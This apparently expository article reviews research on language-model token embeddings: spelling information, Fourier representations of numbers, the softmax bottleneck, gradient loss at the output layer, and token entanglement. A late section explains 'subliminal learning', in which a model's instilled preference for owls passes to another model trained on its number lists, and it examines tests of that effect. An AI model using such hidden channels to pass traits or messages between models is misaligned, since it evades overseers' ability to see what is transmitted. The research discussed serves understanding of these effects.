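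The order of the neighbors would make sense if similar contexts produce similar rows. "Run" can replace "run" in almost any sentence if the word's position changes, but "runs" needs a different subject. Guha found that some tokens are the nearest neighbor of ten or more others, and that these clusters contain both capitalized and inflected forms, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats".

### Grammar, meaning, language and frequency

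Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, tested for grammar indirectly. They trained a tagger to predict parts of speech and types of names from the embedding rows of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. A second classifier received only the tagger's output and had to decide whether the token contained a certain letter. It scored 61 on average, compared with 50 for random vectors. It scored highest for "s" (67), which marks plurals and some verb forms, and "y" (65), which appears in about 85% of English adverbs but only 12% of all words. The tagger's output could help only because GPT-J's rows contain grammatical information.

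A token's nearest neighbors also reflect its meaning. In Shravan's small model, the ten nearest tokens to "nation" include "world", "population", "regime" and "establishment", along with "Nation" and fragments such as "itution". Guha found that words related only in meaning, such as "cat" and "dog", have lower cosine similarities than variants of one word. Guha speculates that the vectors for "cat" and "dog" may both point partly in a common direction for animals without being very close to each other.

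Whether the embedding table groups tokens by language or by meaning depends on the model. Andrea Wen-Yi and David Mimno compared two multilingual model families in *Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (2023). In XLM-RoBERTa, linear classifiers could separate tokens by writing system with an average accuracy of 99.2%. In mT5, the 50 nearest neighbors of a token came from 7.6 writing systems on average and were often translations of it. Both models were trained on text in many languages, so multilingual training doesn't by itself determine how the table groups tokens.

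Frequency accounts for some of the largest differences between word vectors. Shravan cites a 2018 study by Mu and Viswanath, who found that the vectors share a mean direction and that a few other strong directions mostly encode frequency. Removing the mean and these other directions improved the vectors' performance in other tasks. Since frequent words tend to be short, a probe can estimate a token's length from its frequency. Long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so this can make an embedding table seem to contain more information about spelling than it does.

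### King minus man plus woman

The best-known claim about meaning in word vectors is that "king" − "man" + "woman" is close to "queen". If one direction represented royalty and another gender, subtracting "man" would remove the male part and adding "woman" would supply the female part. Guha tried this with the embedding table of a recent language model. Both "queen" and "girl" were among the 40 tokens nearest to the result, but "queen" wasn't first, even though Guha had excluded all tokens that contain "king", "woman" or "women".

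To see why this exclusion matters, suppose all rows have length 1 and their cosines are those in the following table, which are invented but plausible in size for a recent model. Each token's dot product with the result is then its cosine with "king", minus its cosine with "man", plus its cosine with "woman".

| Token | Cosine with "king" | Cosine with "man" | Cosine with "woman" | Dot product with the result |
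|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| woman | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.70 |
| King | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| queen | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The two words we added rank highest because each has a cosine of 1 with itself, while different words are nearly perpendicular. Typographic variants such as "King" come next. "Queen" can rank first only if we exclude all of these, even though the table in this example contains some information about gender.

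"Queen" is already close to "king" before any arithmetic, and "girl" is close to "woman". The arithmetic has helped only if "queen" ranks higher for the whole expression than for "king" alone. Tal Linzen raised this problem for older word vectors in 2016, when he showed that much of their success with analogies depended on excluding the input words and on answers that were already close to one of them. A place in the top 40 of a large vocabulary is very unlikely by chance, so Guha's result is good evidence that the table relates these words by meaning, but much weaker evidence for a gender direction precise enough to calculate with.

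### How a model learns spelling without seeing letters

A token's vector contains some information about its spelling, although the token's number contains none. In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) trained a small network on 32,000 tokens to spell a token from its row of the embedding table alone, then tested it on 1,000 others. It spelled 32.9% of the test tokens perfectly with the rows of GPT-2 medium and none with random vectors. Some of this success came from near-duplicates, since a network that has learned "dog" can guess "dogs". After Itzhak and Levy removed training tokens that were similar to the test tokens or shared a dictionary form with them, the network still spelled 16.5% correctly.

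Kaushal and Mahowald asked only whether a token contains a given letter. They report an average score of 93.7 for GPT-J, where guessing would score 50. But they also report scores of 83 to 86 for the vowels "a", "e", "o" and "u", and the only letters they name as scoring above 93 are rare ones. Sato and Sasano (2026) report in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* that the average matches only the score for "z" in a figure from the earlier paper. When they repeated the test with all letters, GPT-J's accuracy was 88.0%. When they used tokens of equal length with and without the letter, GPT-J's accuracy fell to 84.0% and GPT-2's fell from 79.4% to 75.5%. The rows therefore contain information about spelling, but less than the first reports suggested.

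To find out where information about a token's spelling comes from, Sato and Sasano trained a small GPT-style model several times on altered text. In one version, they gave each vocabulary item its own random string of letters, so that "she" always became "wij". This kept the grammar and meaning of sentences but broke their connection with spelling. In another, they replaced every letter at random each time it occurred. They also compared subword tokens with a vocabulary of whole words.

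| Training text | Subword tokens | Whole words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| A random string for each vocabulary item | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Random letters everywhere | 58.2% | 50.0% |

When tokens are whole words, the model can learn spelling only from its connection with meaning and grammar. When Sato and Sasano removed inflections such as "-s" and "-ed" from the training text, accuracy fell from 61.2% to 58.2%. Also removing endings such as "-ly" and "-tion" reduced it to 57.3%. Groups of words that are similar in both meaning and spelling, such as "slip", "slide" and "slope", may also help.

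The 58.2% for random letters is more surprising, since such text has no spelling rules to learn. It results from the tokenizer, which builds tokens by merging pairs of letters in a fixed order of priority. If "b" and "c" merge before "c" and "d", " abcd" becomes " a" and "bcd", but with the opposite priority it becomes " ab" and "cd". Whether two tokens can be adjacent therefore depends on their letters. A model that predicts the next token learns these restrictions, which are similar for tokens with the same letters in the same places. In a test with an artificial tokenizer, accuracy was 62.4%, and it fell to 50.1% when the researchers replaced every token with a random one of the same length.

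In real words, the earlier letters also limit which letters can follow. Sato and Sasano cut ordinary English into three-letter blocks regardless of the tokenizer's merges, so "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". The probe did no better than guessing (50.1%) on blocks at the start of a word, but this restriction raised its accuracy to 80.3% on later blocks.

Kaushal and Mahowald suggested that models may also learn which letters a token contains because the same word can appear as different tokens, depending on spaces, endings and typing errors. For example, GPT tokenizers split "dictionary" into "d" and "ictionary" when there is no space before it. Kaushal and Mahowald estimated that a long word is split in over 200 different ways in a large collection of text. Knowing the letters would help a model treat all of these splits as the same word. In simple word vectors, splitting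 5% of words at random raised the probe's score from 63.2 to 66.0, but splitting half of them lowered it to 62.3, probably because each token then had fewer examples.

These experiments used small models. Sato and Sasano note that larger models may use other clues. They also could not rule out that models learn from word lists or explicit spelling rules in the training text.

### Where the rest of the spelling comes from

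Large models can spell much better than these probes. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022) reports that sufficiently large models spell nearly perfectly even though they never see letters. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), Hiraoka and Inui found that Llama 3 8B, given three examples, correctly spelled 94.4% of a set of tokens with at least five letters. They also trained separate probes to predict each of the first five letters from a token's row. In three of the four models tested, accuracy was over 80% for the first letter and declined steadily after that. In the fourth, Amber, even the first letter was difficult to predict.

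Probes on the hidden states of higher layers predicted all five letters almost perfectly in most of the models. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose sharply a little before the middle of the network. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the model stores most spelling information in its layers and uses the embedding table mainly for the first letter.

However, this comparison favors the higher layers. To predict the third letter of "token", the higher-layer probe used a hidden state computed after the model had read "t" and "o", which narrow down the next letter. The probe on the embedding table received only the token's row. This can't explain the whole difference in Amber, because the difference also appears for the first letter, which has no letters before it. For later letters, though, the table may contain more information than the comparison suggests.

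Itzhak and Levy tested whether a model benefits from an embedding table that already encodes its tokens' complete spelling. Before ordinary training, they trained the rows to encode letters until a probe could spell 93.5% of unseen tokens. Within 1,000 steps, the model had almost the same loss as one that started with random rows, and after that their losses on held-out text never differed by more than 0.01. In that setting, either the model quickly learned the spelling information it needed, or that information was of little use.

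### Numbers as angles

Most tokenizers have single tokens for small numbers, and GPT-2's has one for every number up to 520. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) put GPT-2 XL's embeddings for the numbers 0 to 520 in order and used a Fourier transform to express each coordinate's sequence of values as a sum of waves. The strongest fast waves repeated every 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 numbers, and other models' embeddings showed similar patterns.

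A pair of waves with period 10, one sine and one cosine, places the numbers on a circle in steps of 36 degrees. 3, 13 and 23 are at the same point, so the angle gives the last digit. To add two numbers, we add their angles and drop full turns. Zhou and colleagues use 15 + 93 as their example, and its angles work out as follows:

| Period | Angle of 15 | Angle of 93 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
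| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | The answer is even |
| 5 | 0° | 216° | 216° | The remainder after division by 5 is 3 |
| 10 | 180° | 108° | 288° | The last digit is 8 |

The vectors contain the sines and cosines of the angles, not the angles themselves, so a network needs a rule that combines them:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

For period 10, this is (−1)(−0.31) − (0)(0.95) = 0.31, the cosine of 288 degrees. A similar formula gives the sine. These fast waves can't distinguish 108 from 8 or 208. Slow waves show roughly how large the answer is. If they narrow it to ten consecutive numbers, only one of those numbers ends in 8.

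Zhou and colleagues found that a GPT-2 XL they had trained further on addition used both kinds of wave. It solved 99.7% of new problems. Removing the fast waves from the outputs of all layers reduced this to 27%, and removing the slow ones reduced it to 6%. Without the slow waves in the feed-forward parts, the answers tended to be wrong by 10, 50 or 100, so their last digit was still correct. Without the fast waves in the attention parts, the errors were smaller than 6.

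Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe representations of numbers as a helix in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. The helix combines a component that grows steadily with the number with circles that have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The steady component and one circle together form a shape like a coiled spring. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) gives evidence of this wave pattern in hidden states across several models and layers. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) used a probe based on sine waves to identify numbers from their embedding rows almost perfectly in several models, but not in OLMo 2 32B. In models with the pattern, some arithmetic errors involved numbers whose rows fit it poorly, and moving these rows closer to the pattern improved the answers.

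But a strong wave in the table doesn't guarantee that a model can use it. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same periods in every pretrained model it examined, in older word vectors, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. The count probably has these periods because people write round numbers more often than others.

Fu and colleagues then trained three networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text and used a linear probe to predict a number's remainder from its row. They scored guessing as 0% and perfect prediction as 100%. For the last digit, which is the remainder after division by 10, the Transformer scored 85%, and Gated DeltaNet, a newer design without standard attention, scored 78%. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored about 0%, although its wave with period 10 was stronger than the Transformer's. The LSTM's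 average rows for the ten last digits also differed, but the rows for individual numbers were scattered so widely around those averages that the groups overlapped.

The training text also mattered. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random according to its frequency, the waves remained, but the Transformer's probe score fell to chance. Number frequencies alone can therefore produce the waves, but a probe can read remainders only if the model also learns from which numbers and words occur together. The evidence for usable number circles in large models includes more than the waves. Fu and colleagues also got nearly perfect probe scores for periods 2, 5 and 10 in published models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, and Zhou and colleagues' removal experiments show that at least one model uses the waves.

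### Assembling words from several tokens

Many words and names have no row of their own. GPT tokenizers split " dictionaries" into " diction" and "aries", for example. Neither row can represent the whole word without being wrong for other words that contain the same piece, so the layers have to combine the pieces. At the position of "aries", attention can copy information from " diction" into the hidden state. A feed-forward layer can then respond to the combination and add a vector for dictionaries. This has to happen at the last piece, because earlier positions can't receive information from later ones.

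*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan et al., 2025) presents evidence that models combine the pieces of a split word into a representation of the whole word, mainly in their early and middle layers. They did this even when the split was unnatural, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", or when the word contained a typing error. The researchers also took the hidden state at the last piece of a word and gave it to the model as an input vector, in place of a row from the embedding table. The model treated it as the complete word, although it had never received such a vector as input in training.

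The layers thus supply meanings for many more words than the vocabulary contains. In principle, they could do the same for single-token words. Even if the embedding rows carried no meaning, the first layer could tell the tokens apart as long as the rows were nearly perpendicular, and its feed-forward part could then add each token's properties.

### Models trained without meaning in the table

Andrey Bochkov tested this in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) by computing the input vectors from images of the written characters and keeping them frozen while the rest of the model learned from text. The models still learned to write coherently. Bochkov reports that they also scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, than otherwise identical models with trainable input vectors. Small models usually score close to guessing on MMLU, so the coherent writing is stronger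 evidence than the higher scores.

Shravan compared an ordinary trained embedding table with input vectors computed from each token's bytes and their positions. For the computed vectors, training can change only one linear map, which all tokens share. This map has 3.1 million parameters, while the table for the same model has 38.6 million. "Nation" and "notion" differ in one letter out of six, so they start with similar computed vectors whatever their meanings. In three training runs of each kind, the average loss on held-out text was 3.295 with the computed vectors and 3.378 with the trained table.

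The lower loss doesn't show that a table without meaning is better, because the ordinary model used one table for both input and output, while the spelling-based model had a separate output table. Shravan did not test an ordinary model with two tables. But if the input rows had to contain learned meanings, we would expect the spelling-based model to perform clearly worse, and it didn't. After two layers, the nearest neighbors of "nation" in that model were still similarly spelled tokens such as "ration". The model must therefore have added most of the meaning in later layers, or in components too small to change the neighbors.

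In the model with the trained table, the first two layers reduced the share of neighbors from the same word family from 28% to 16%, and the neighbors of "nation" became mostly fragments and names from sports and games. Some similarities in the table may be useful only at the start of the computation, or only at the output.

Learned rows can still help a lot when training data is scarce. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 small only on addition, using about 54,000 problems. When all its parameters started out random, it solved 54% of new problems. When it instead used a pretrained model's embedding table, kept frozen, and only the other parameters started out random, it solved 100% in each of five runs. The table contained number patterns learned from a vast amount of text, which the model had not learned from the small set of problems. A model trained on ordinary text has far more chances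 to learn such patterns in its layers.

No layers come after the output table to do this work, so its rows need shared components such as the one for plural nouns. In a model with tied embeddings, the input rows also contain these components, whether or not the first layer needs them.

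## What the shortage of dimensions costs at the output

GPT-2 small computes 50,257 logits from a hidden state of only 768 numbers, so it cannot produce most combinations of logits, whatever its layers compute. How much this matters depends on whether the combinations it can produce include good predictions, and on whether training finds them.

### The rank of the logit matrix

Suppose we run a model on many contexts and write the logits for each one as a row of a matrix. The logits for one context are z = Wh, a weighted sum of the d columns of W with the numbers in h as weights. Every row of the logit matrix is therefore a weighted sum of the same d vectors, so the matrix has rank at most d, even for billions of contexts. Converting logits to log probabilities subtracts the same number from every logit in a row, which raises the rank by at most one.

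In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) compared this limit with the rank of the matrix of true log probabilities, which has an entry for every token in every context. If that rank exceeds d + 1, the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context, however good its layers are. They called this the softmax bottleneck.

Nobody knows the true probabilities of language, so Yang and colleagues could not prove that their matrix has a high rank, but they argued that it does. "North" often precedes "Korea" in news about international politics but rarely in a textbook on American history, and they expected such dependence on context to raise the rank. A low rank would also mean that a few hundred basic meanings combine to form all the others, and they knew of no such set in linguistics. Finally, their own output layer, which averages several softmaxes and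 so escapes the limit, predicted text better than an ordinary one. But *On the SoftMax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models* (2021) compared many output layers and found only a weak correlation between higher rank and better predictions.

The rank also doesn't measure how large the errors are. A matrix can have full rank and still be very close to one of rank 769. To judge how much the limit matters, we have to look at which predictions it excludes.

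### Four tokens that depend on each other

A table with V rows and rank d has V − d independent relations among its rows, or 49,489 in GPT-2 small. Each relation between rows is also a relation between logits, and it holds in every context. Chang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks*, give the example of a parallelogram formed by four words. If the vectors for "king" and "woman" have the same sum as those for "queen" and "man", the logits of the two pairs also have equal sums. After the softmax, this becomes

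p(king) × p(woman) = p(queen) × p(man)

Suppose the next word in a story about a king and a woman should be "king" or "woman", with a probability of 50% each. The model can't produce this distribution. If both words had a probability above 25%, the product on the left would exceed 1/16. "Queen" and "man" would then need a combined probability above 50%, and the total would exceed 100%. The best the model can do is give each of the four words 25%.

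In real tables, such parallelograms are only approximate, so the two sums differ slightly. The model can use this difference to favor "king" and "woman", but the hidden state must have a large component in that direction, which may also raise the logits of other tokens.

If the rows had no special structure, any linear relation among them would involve at least d + 1 tokens. With d = 768, that is 769 tokens, and a relation among so many hardly restricts any single prediction. The harmful relations involve only a few tokens and arise when rows share components such as gender or number. These shared components help a model generalize, but they can also make it confuse particular words.

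### Tokens that can never rank first

A more severe restriction affects tokens whose vectors lie between those of other tokens. Consider four tokens in two dimensions:

| Token | Vector | Logit for h = (1, 1) | Logit for h = (2, 3) | Logit for h = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (4, 0) | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| green | (−2, 4) | 2 | 8 | −6 |
| blue | (−2, −4) | −6 | −16 | 2 |
| mauve | (1, 1) | 2 | 5 | 0 |

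The vector for "mauve" lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. It equals 1/2 of "red" plus 3/8 of "green" plus 1/8 of "blue", with weights that add up to 1. For any hidden state, the logit of "mauve" is therefore the same weighted average of the other three logits. Since an average can't exceed the largest of its inputs, "mauve" never has the highest logit alone. Even a hidden state that points exactly along the vector for "mauve" gives "red" a higher logit. A model that always picks the most probable token would therefore never write "mauve", whose probability never rises above about 27%.

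In d dimensions, a token can't score higher than every other token if its vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors. Any token whose vector isn't such an average scores highest for some hidden state.

David Demeter and colleagues described this weakness in 2020 and found evidence of it in small language models. In 2022, Andreas Grivas and colleagues developed an exact test for it and found such tokens in only 13 of 150 public language and translation models. The tokens were so rare in text that they were unlikely to affect quality. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) cites this work as evidence that the problem seldom occurs in practice.

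We can see why from the simplest hidden state for a token, one that points along the token's own vector. Another token can score as high only if its vector's length, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them, is at least the length of the first token's vector. The other vector would have to be at least twice as long at a cosine of 0.5, and ten times as long at 0.1. When vectors are nearly perpendicular, only tokens with unusually short vectors risk being outscored.

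### How little is enough for the most likely tokens

Two dimensions are enough to rank any token first if the token vectors are at different points on a circle of radius 1. Godey and Artzi prove this by choosing a hidden state that points in the same direction as the token's vector. If the hidden state has length 0, every token has a probability of 1/V. As its length increases, the chosen token's probability approaches 100%, so any probability in between can be reached at some length.

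The proof assumes perfect precision, but neighboring tokens on such a crowded circle are indistinguishable in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The next most likely tokens after the top one would also be its neighbors on the circle, whatever the context.

Both problems are much smaller with hundreds of dimensions. Many programs that generate text discard the unlikely tokens before picking one, so a model often needs accurate probabilities for only the most likely tokens. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove that even a random output table can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of top tokens, and their tests on random and trained tables support the result. They also derive limits on how many probabilities any trained table can specify.

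A rough calculation shows how the result is possible. If the token vectors are 128,256 random vectors of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, and the hidden state is L times the sum of 40 of them, then each of those 40 tokens has a logit of about L. The other logits have a typical size of about 0.1L, by the interference formula from earlier, and the largest is about 0.5L. With a large enough L, the 40 tokens receive nearly all the probability, and small changes to their vectors' weights in the sum set the proportions among them. But the hidden state has only d numbers, so it can't set more than d probabilities independently.

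Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested the limit on real text. He took about 84,000 contexts from the training data of the Pythia models and counted which tokens followed each one. He then fitted a table of width 2,560, the width of Pythia 2.8B, along with one hidden state per context. No network computed these hidden states, so rank was the only restriction. The fitted predictions were much closer to the counted frequencies than those of any trained Pythia model, including the 12-billion-parameter one.

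The rank limit therefore can't explain most of the models' errors on those contexts. But 84,000 contexts are few compared with the roughly 300 billion predictions that a Pythia model makes during training. Izzo notes that the sampled contexts together occur about 254 billion times in the data, which makes the comparison less lopsided. Still, we don't know whether a table of this width could fit many more contexts equally well.

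### What the output layer passes back

An output table that can express good predictions may still make them hard to learn, and Godey and Artzi argue that this is the more serious effect of the bottleneck. For one context, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is a list of V numbers, which are the tokens' predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct token's. Backpropagation multiplies this list by the output table, and only the resulting d numbers reach the hidden state and the layers below it. Any part of the list that is perpendicular to all d columns of the table becomes zero.

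The restriction also applies to the logits of all contexts together. A training step changes the hidden states and the output table. To first order, each change adds a matrix of rank at most d to the logit matrix, so the total change has rank at most 2d. The most effective small change to the logits would follow the gradient of the loss with respect to them, and Godey and Artzi prove that this gradient usually has a rank close to V.

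The proof uses contexts that have only one continuation in the training text, such as "down-to-" followed by "earth". In each one, the gradient is negative for the correct token and positive for all others, and the entries add up to zero. If we pick contexts with different correct tokens and keep only the columns for those tokens, each row has one negative entry that is larger in magnitude than the sum of the others, as long as some tokens are left out. Such rows are always linearly independent. Since most tokens are the only continuation of some context, the rank is close to V.

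As with the logit matrix, the gradient's high rank doesn't by itself mean that much of the gradient is lost. In Pythia-1B, fewer than 1,000 directions account for 70% of the gradient, although reconstructing it almost exactly for a batch of 500,000 tokens takes up to 30,000 directions. An output table aligned with the most important directions could therefore pass on a large share of the gradient.

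Trained tables aren't aligned in this way. In models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families, Godey and Artzi found that the part of the gradient the output layer discards was 95% to 99% as long as the whole gradient.

If the discarded part has 95% of the original gradient's length, the surviving part has 31%, and if the discarded part has 99%, the surviving part has 14%. The percentages total more than 100 because the two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up, not their lengths. Godey and Artzi also report cosines of mostly 0.1 to 0.3 between the original gradient and the surviving part. This is the same finding in another form, because the cosine between a vector and its projection is the projection's length divided by the vector's.

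A random table would lose about as much of the gradient. A random subspace of d dimensions contains on average d/V of a vector's squared length. In Llama 3 8B, with a width d of 4,096 and a vocabulary V of 128,256, this is 3.2%. The surviving part then has 18% of the gradient's length (the square root of 3.2%), and the discarded part has 98%. *Copy-Paste Language Models*, a second paper by Godey and Artzi (2026), reports that output layers lose as much as random matrices of the same shape. The loss therefore depends almost entirely on the ratio of width to vocabulary size, and training does little to reduce it.

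It is debatable how much harm discarding part of the gradient does. The gradient that reaches the hidden state still gives its exact direction of steepest descent. The discarded part describes changes to the logits that no hidden state could produce with the current table. To show that the discarded part matters, Godey and Artzi changed the logits by the same amount along their full gradient and along the direction available through the hidden state. The full gradient reduced the loss far more, often by orders of magnitude, and the gap was smaller in wider models. But a model that could adjust every logit in every context separately would only memorize its training text. A better comparison is between real models with narrower and wider output layers.

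### Training with a narrower output layer

Godey and Artzi trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters each on 11 billion tokens of educational web text. All had six layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. They differed only in the output layer, which reduced the hidden state to D dimensions before computing the logits, so the logit matrix had rank at most D. The scores below are average accuracies on six multiple-choice benchmarks. LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, and lower perplexity is better.

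| Output rank D | Parameters in the output layer | Average score | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 million | 42.0 | 406.6 |
| 64 | 3 million | 45.2 | 129.7 |
| 128 | 7 million | 46.3 | 73.2 |
| 256 | 14 million | 49.1 | 47.9 |
| 512 | 27 million | 49.2 | 43.3 |
| 1,024 | 55 million | 50.4 | 38.1 |
| 2,048 | 109 million | 50.5 | 37.6 |
| 4,096 | 218 million | 50.8 | 37.3 |

The model with D = 4,096 needed 700 million tokens to reach the final loss of the model with D = 32, so it trained about 16 times as fast. But few developers would build a large model with an output rank of 32. Most of the improvement occurs below D = 1,024, and large models are usually wider than that.

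The models with a higher rank also have more parameters, but Godey and Artzi consider the differences in performance too large for this to explain. The table supports this view for the low ranks. Increasing the rank from 32 to 256 adds only about 12 million parameters, less than 1% of the model, but raises the average score by 7 points. Increasing it from 1,024 to 4,096 adds over 160 million parameters and raises the score by 0.4 points. This smaller gain could easily be due to the added parameters, or to chance, since only one model was trained at each rank.

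The experiment also can't separate the two effects of a low rank, either of which could explain the poor results. An output layer with D = 32 passes back less of the gradient, and it can express fewer predictions.

### A language of repeated symbols

To separate these effects, Godey and Artzi invented a language in which each text is a single random symbol, repeated. After the first symbol, a model only has to copy it. They trained a model on this language with vocabularies ranging from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. The model had a width of 576 and 106 million parameters outside its token tables. The larger the vocabulary, the more slowly the model learned. With the largest vocabulary, it failed to converge properly at any learning rate they tried, and it often wrote wrong symbols after a few correct ones.

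The model fails to learn this task even though a width of 576 is ample for expressing a solution. If the output vectors are random and have length 1, a hidden state of length 20 in the direction of the correct symbol's vector gives that symbol a probability above 99.9%, even with 131,072 symbols.

But a larger vocabulary also gives the model less training on each symbol. Godey and Artzi point out that even in the largest vocabulary, each symbol occurs about 300 times in training, but these occurrences come from only about five texts of 64 symbols each. With 1,024 symbols, there are 625 texts for each. The rows of the tables therefore receive far fewer useful updates when the vocabulary is large, apart from any compression of the gradient. However, tying the embeddings made no strong difference, which is evidence against this explanation. With tied embeddings, even the random starting vectors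 would allow the model to copy, so it would hardly have to learn anything about individual symbols.

Godey and Artzi's *Copy-Paste Language Models* adds a second output component that can predict a token by pointing to its earlier occurrence in the text. With this component, the model solved the repetition task even with 512,000 symbols, where an ordinary model reached only 34% accuracy. This isn't surprising, since the component can copy directly, and two tests on ordinary text are more informative. In a model with 135 million parameters, the component lowered the loss by 0.031, but the improvement shrank to 0.008 when the researchers prevented the component's gradient from reaching the layers below. The component brought no improvement in models trained on single bytes, where the vocabulary of 257 is smaller than the width of 576.

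Both results fit the idea that the component helps by giving the layers a less compressed gradient, but they have other possible explanations. Without the gradient, the layers can't adapt their hidden states to the component, so we would expect it to work less well anyway. Bytes also differ from tokens in more than vocabulary size. For models of ordinary width, the evidence suggests that the bottleneck slows learning, but it doesn't show by how much. There is also no simple fix. Godey and Artzi tried three changes, including making the columns of the output table closer to perpendicular, and each slowed training further.

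### Token entanglement

The overlap between output vectors also links the logits of particular tokens. If something adds α times the output vector of token i to the hidden state, the logit of token j becomes

wⱼ · (h + αwᵢ) = wⱼ · h + α(wⱼ · wᵢ)

It therefore changes by α times the dot product of the two vectors. Researchers call this link token entanglement. The link is equally strong in both directions because the dot product doesn't depend on the order of the vectors. A component that all output vectors share doesn't affect the probabilities, so only overlap beyond the average matters.

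Godey and Artzi show a similar effect in the gradients of GPT-2 models. In the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907", the part of the gradient that survives the output layer favors the correct token most strongly, but it also favors other tokens, many of them related. For "Wayne", these include "Rooney", "Bruce" and "Detroit". For "May", they include "Might", "Must" and other months, and for "1907", nearby years and the unrelated fragment "metry".

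*It's Owl in the Numbers*, a 2025 paper by Amir Zur and colleagues, proposes that entanglement explains an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they trained a second model on these lists, it began to prefer owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning.

The proposed explanation has two steps. The instruction raises the logit of "owl" in the first model, which slightly raises the logits of entangled number tokens such as "087", so these appear more often in the lists. Training on the lists raises the logits of the same numbers in the second model, which raises the logit of "owl". To test the link without training, Zur and colleagues told a model it loved owls and looked for numbers whose probability rose. They then told the model it loved one of those numbers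 and asked for its favorite animal. The associated animal became a more likely answer.

A reader of the post objected that vectors in such a wide space are almost perpendicular, so the shortage of dimensions by itself should cause hardly any overlap. Any substantial overlap would have to come from how training arranged the vectors. The reader suggested measuring the cosine between the two tokens' vectors.

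We can estimate the strength of this link by assuming that the token vectors are random. Llama 3's vocabulary has 1,110 tokens for numbers with one to three digits. At a width of 4,096, the number vector closest to "owl" would have a cosine of only about 0.05 with it. If the vectors have equal lengths, raising the logit of "owl" by 10 would raise that number's logit by 0.5 and make the number about 1.6 times as likely relative to unrelated tokens. This bias would be noticeable over thousands of generated numbers. But raising the number's logit by 10 would also raise the logit of "owl" by only 0.5, which could hardly make owls a model's favorite animal. A large effect would require either much more overlap or another mechanism.

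### Tests of the explanation

Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, measured the overlap for 18 animals and all 1,110 numbers in two Llama 3.1 models. For each animal, he took the cosine between its output vector and each number's, and correlated it with the animal's log probability after a prompt about loving that number. The average correlation was 0.19 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.11 in the 70-billion-parameter one. A correlation of 0.19 corresponds to less than 4% of the variance, so the overlap helps predict a number's effect, but most of the differences between numbers have other causes, especially in the larger model.

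Velmurugan also ran each model on two prompts with different numbers and copied the hidden state at the last position from one run into the other. He measured how closely the final animal score followed the copied state, on a scale where 1 means completely. When he copied the state halfway through the layers, the score was 0.04 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one, so in the larger model the number's influence has largely reached the last position by that point. This doesn't rule out entanglement, because the hidden state could carry that influence as a component along the number's output vector.

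Qwen3 models have no single tokens for numbers such as 087, because their tokenizer splits numbers into digits. For two small Qwen3 models, Velmurugan calculated the probability of each three-digit number from all its digits in order. He then compared how much an animal prompt favored a number with how much the number prompt favored the animal. The correlations between these scores were about 0.1 in the Llama models and about −0.05 in the Qwen3 models. Averaging per digit over numbers of different lengths produced an apparent positive link, entirely because of differences between one-, two- and three-digit numbers. The families differ in more than their tokenizers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

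All these tests use prompts, whereas subliminal learning happens through training. Velmurugan cites Schrodi and colleagues (2026), who argue that transfer during training doesn't require entanglement across the vocabulary, and that a few tokens in the training data and changes to the early layers can matter more.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) examines training with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. In open-weight models, the effect was noisy, and minor changes to the context sometimes changed its size greatly. It could depend on text shared by the training and test prompts, even if they shared only the fixed formatting around each message. Activating the added matrices only at the positions of this shared text reproduced the effect, and deactivating them only there removed it. The overlap between "owl" and "087" in the output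 table is the same at every position, so it alone can't explain why the effect depended on particular positions.

The output table may still contribute to the transfer. Velmurugan also cites a study by Brockers and colleagues (2026), in which models with different hidden layers or architectures could pass on traits if their output tables remained aligned. When the tables are aligned, the numbers relate to the hidden state in the same way in both models, which could help a trait pass between them even if the number and animal tokens hardly overlap.

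## Reading properties from embeddings

Training adjusts a model's layers to the peculiarities of its token vectors, including their overlaps. A researcher studying the vectors has to discover these peculiarities, some of which make a reading look more meaningful than it is.

### Hubs and the shared component

Listing a token's nearest neighbors needs no labels or training. But a cosine adds up every kind of similarity, so the list doesn't show which property two tokens share. They may be neighbors only because both are rare.

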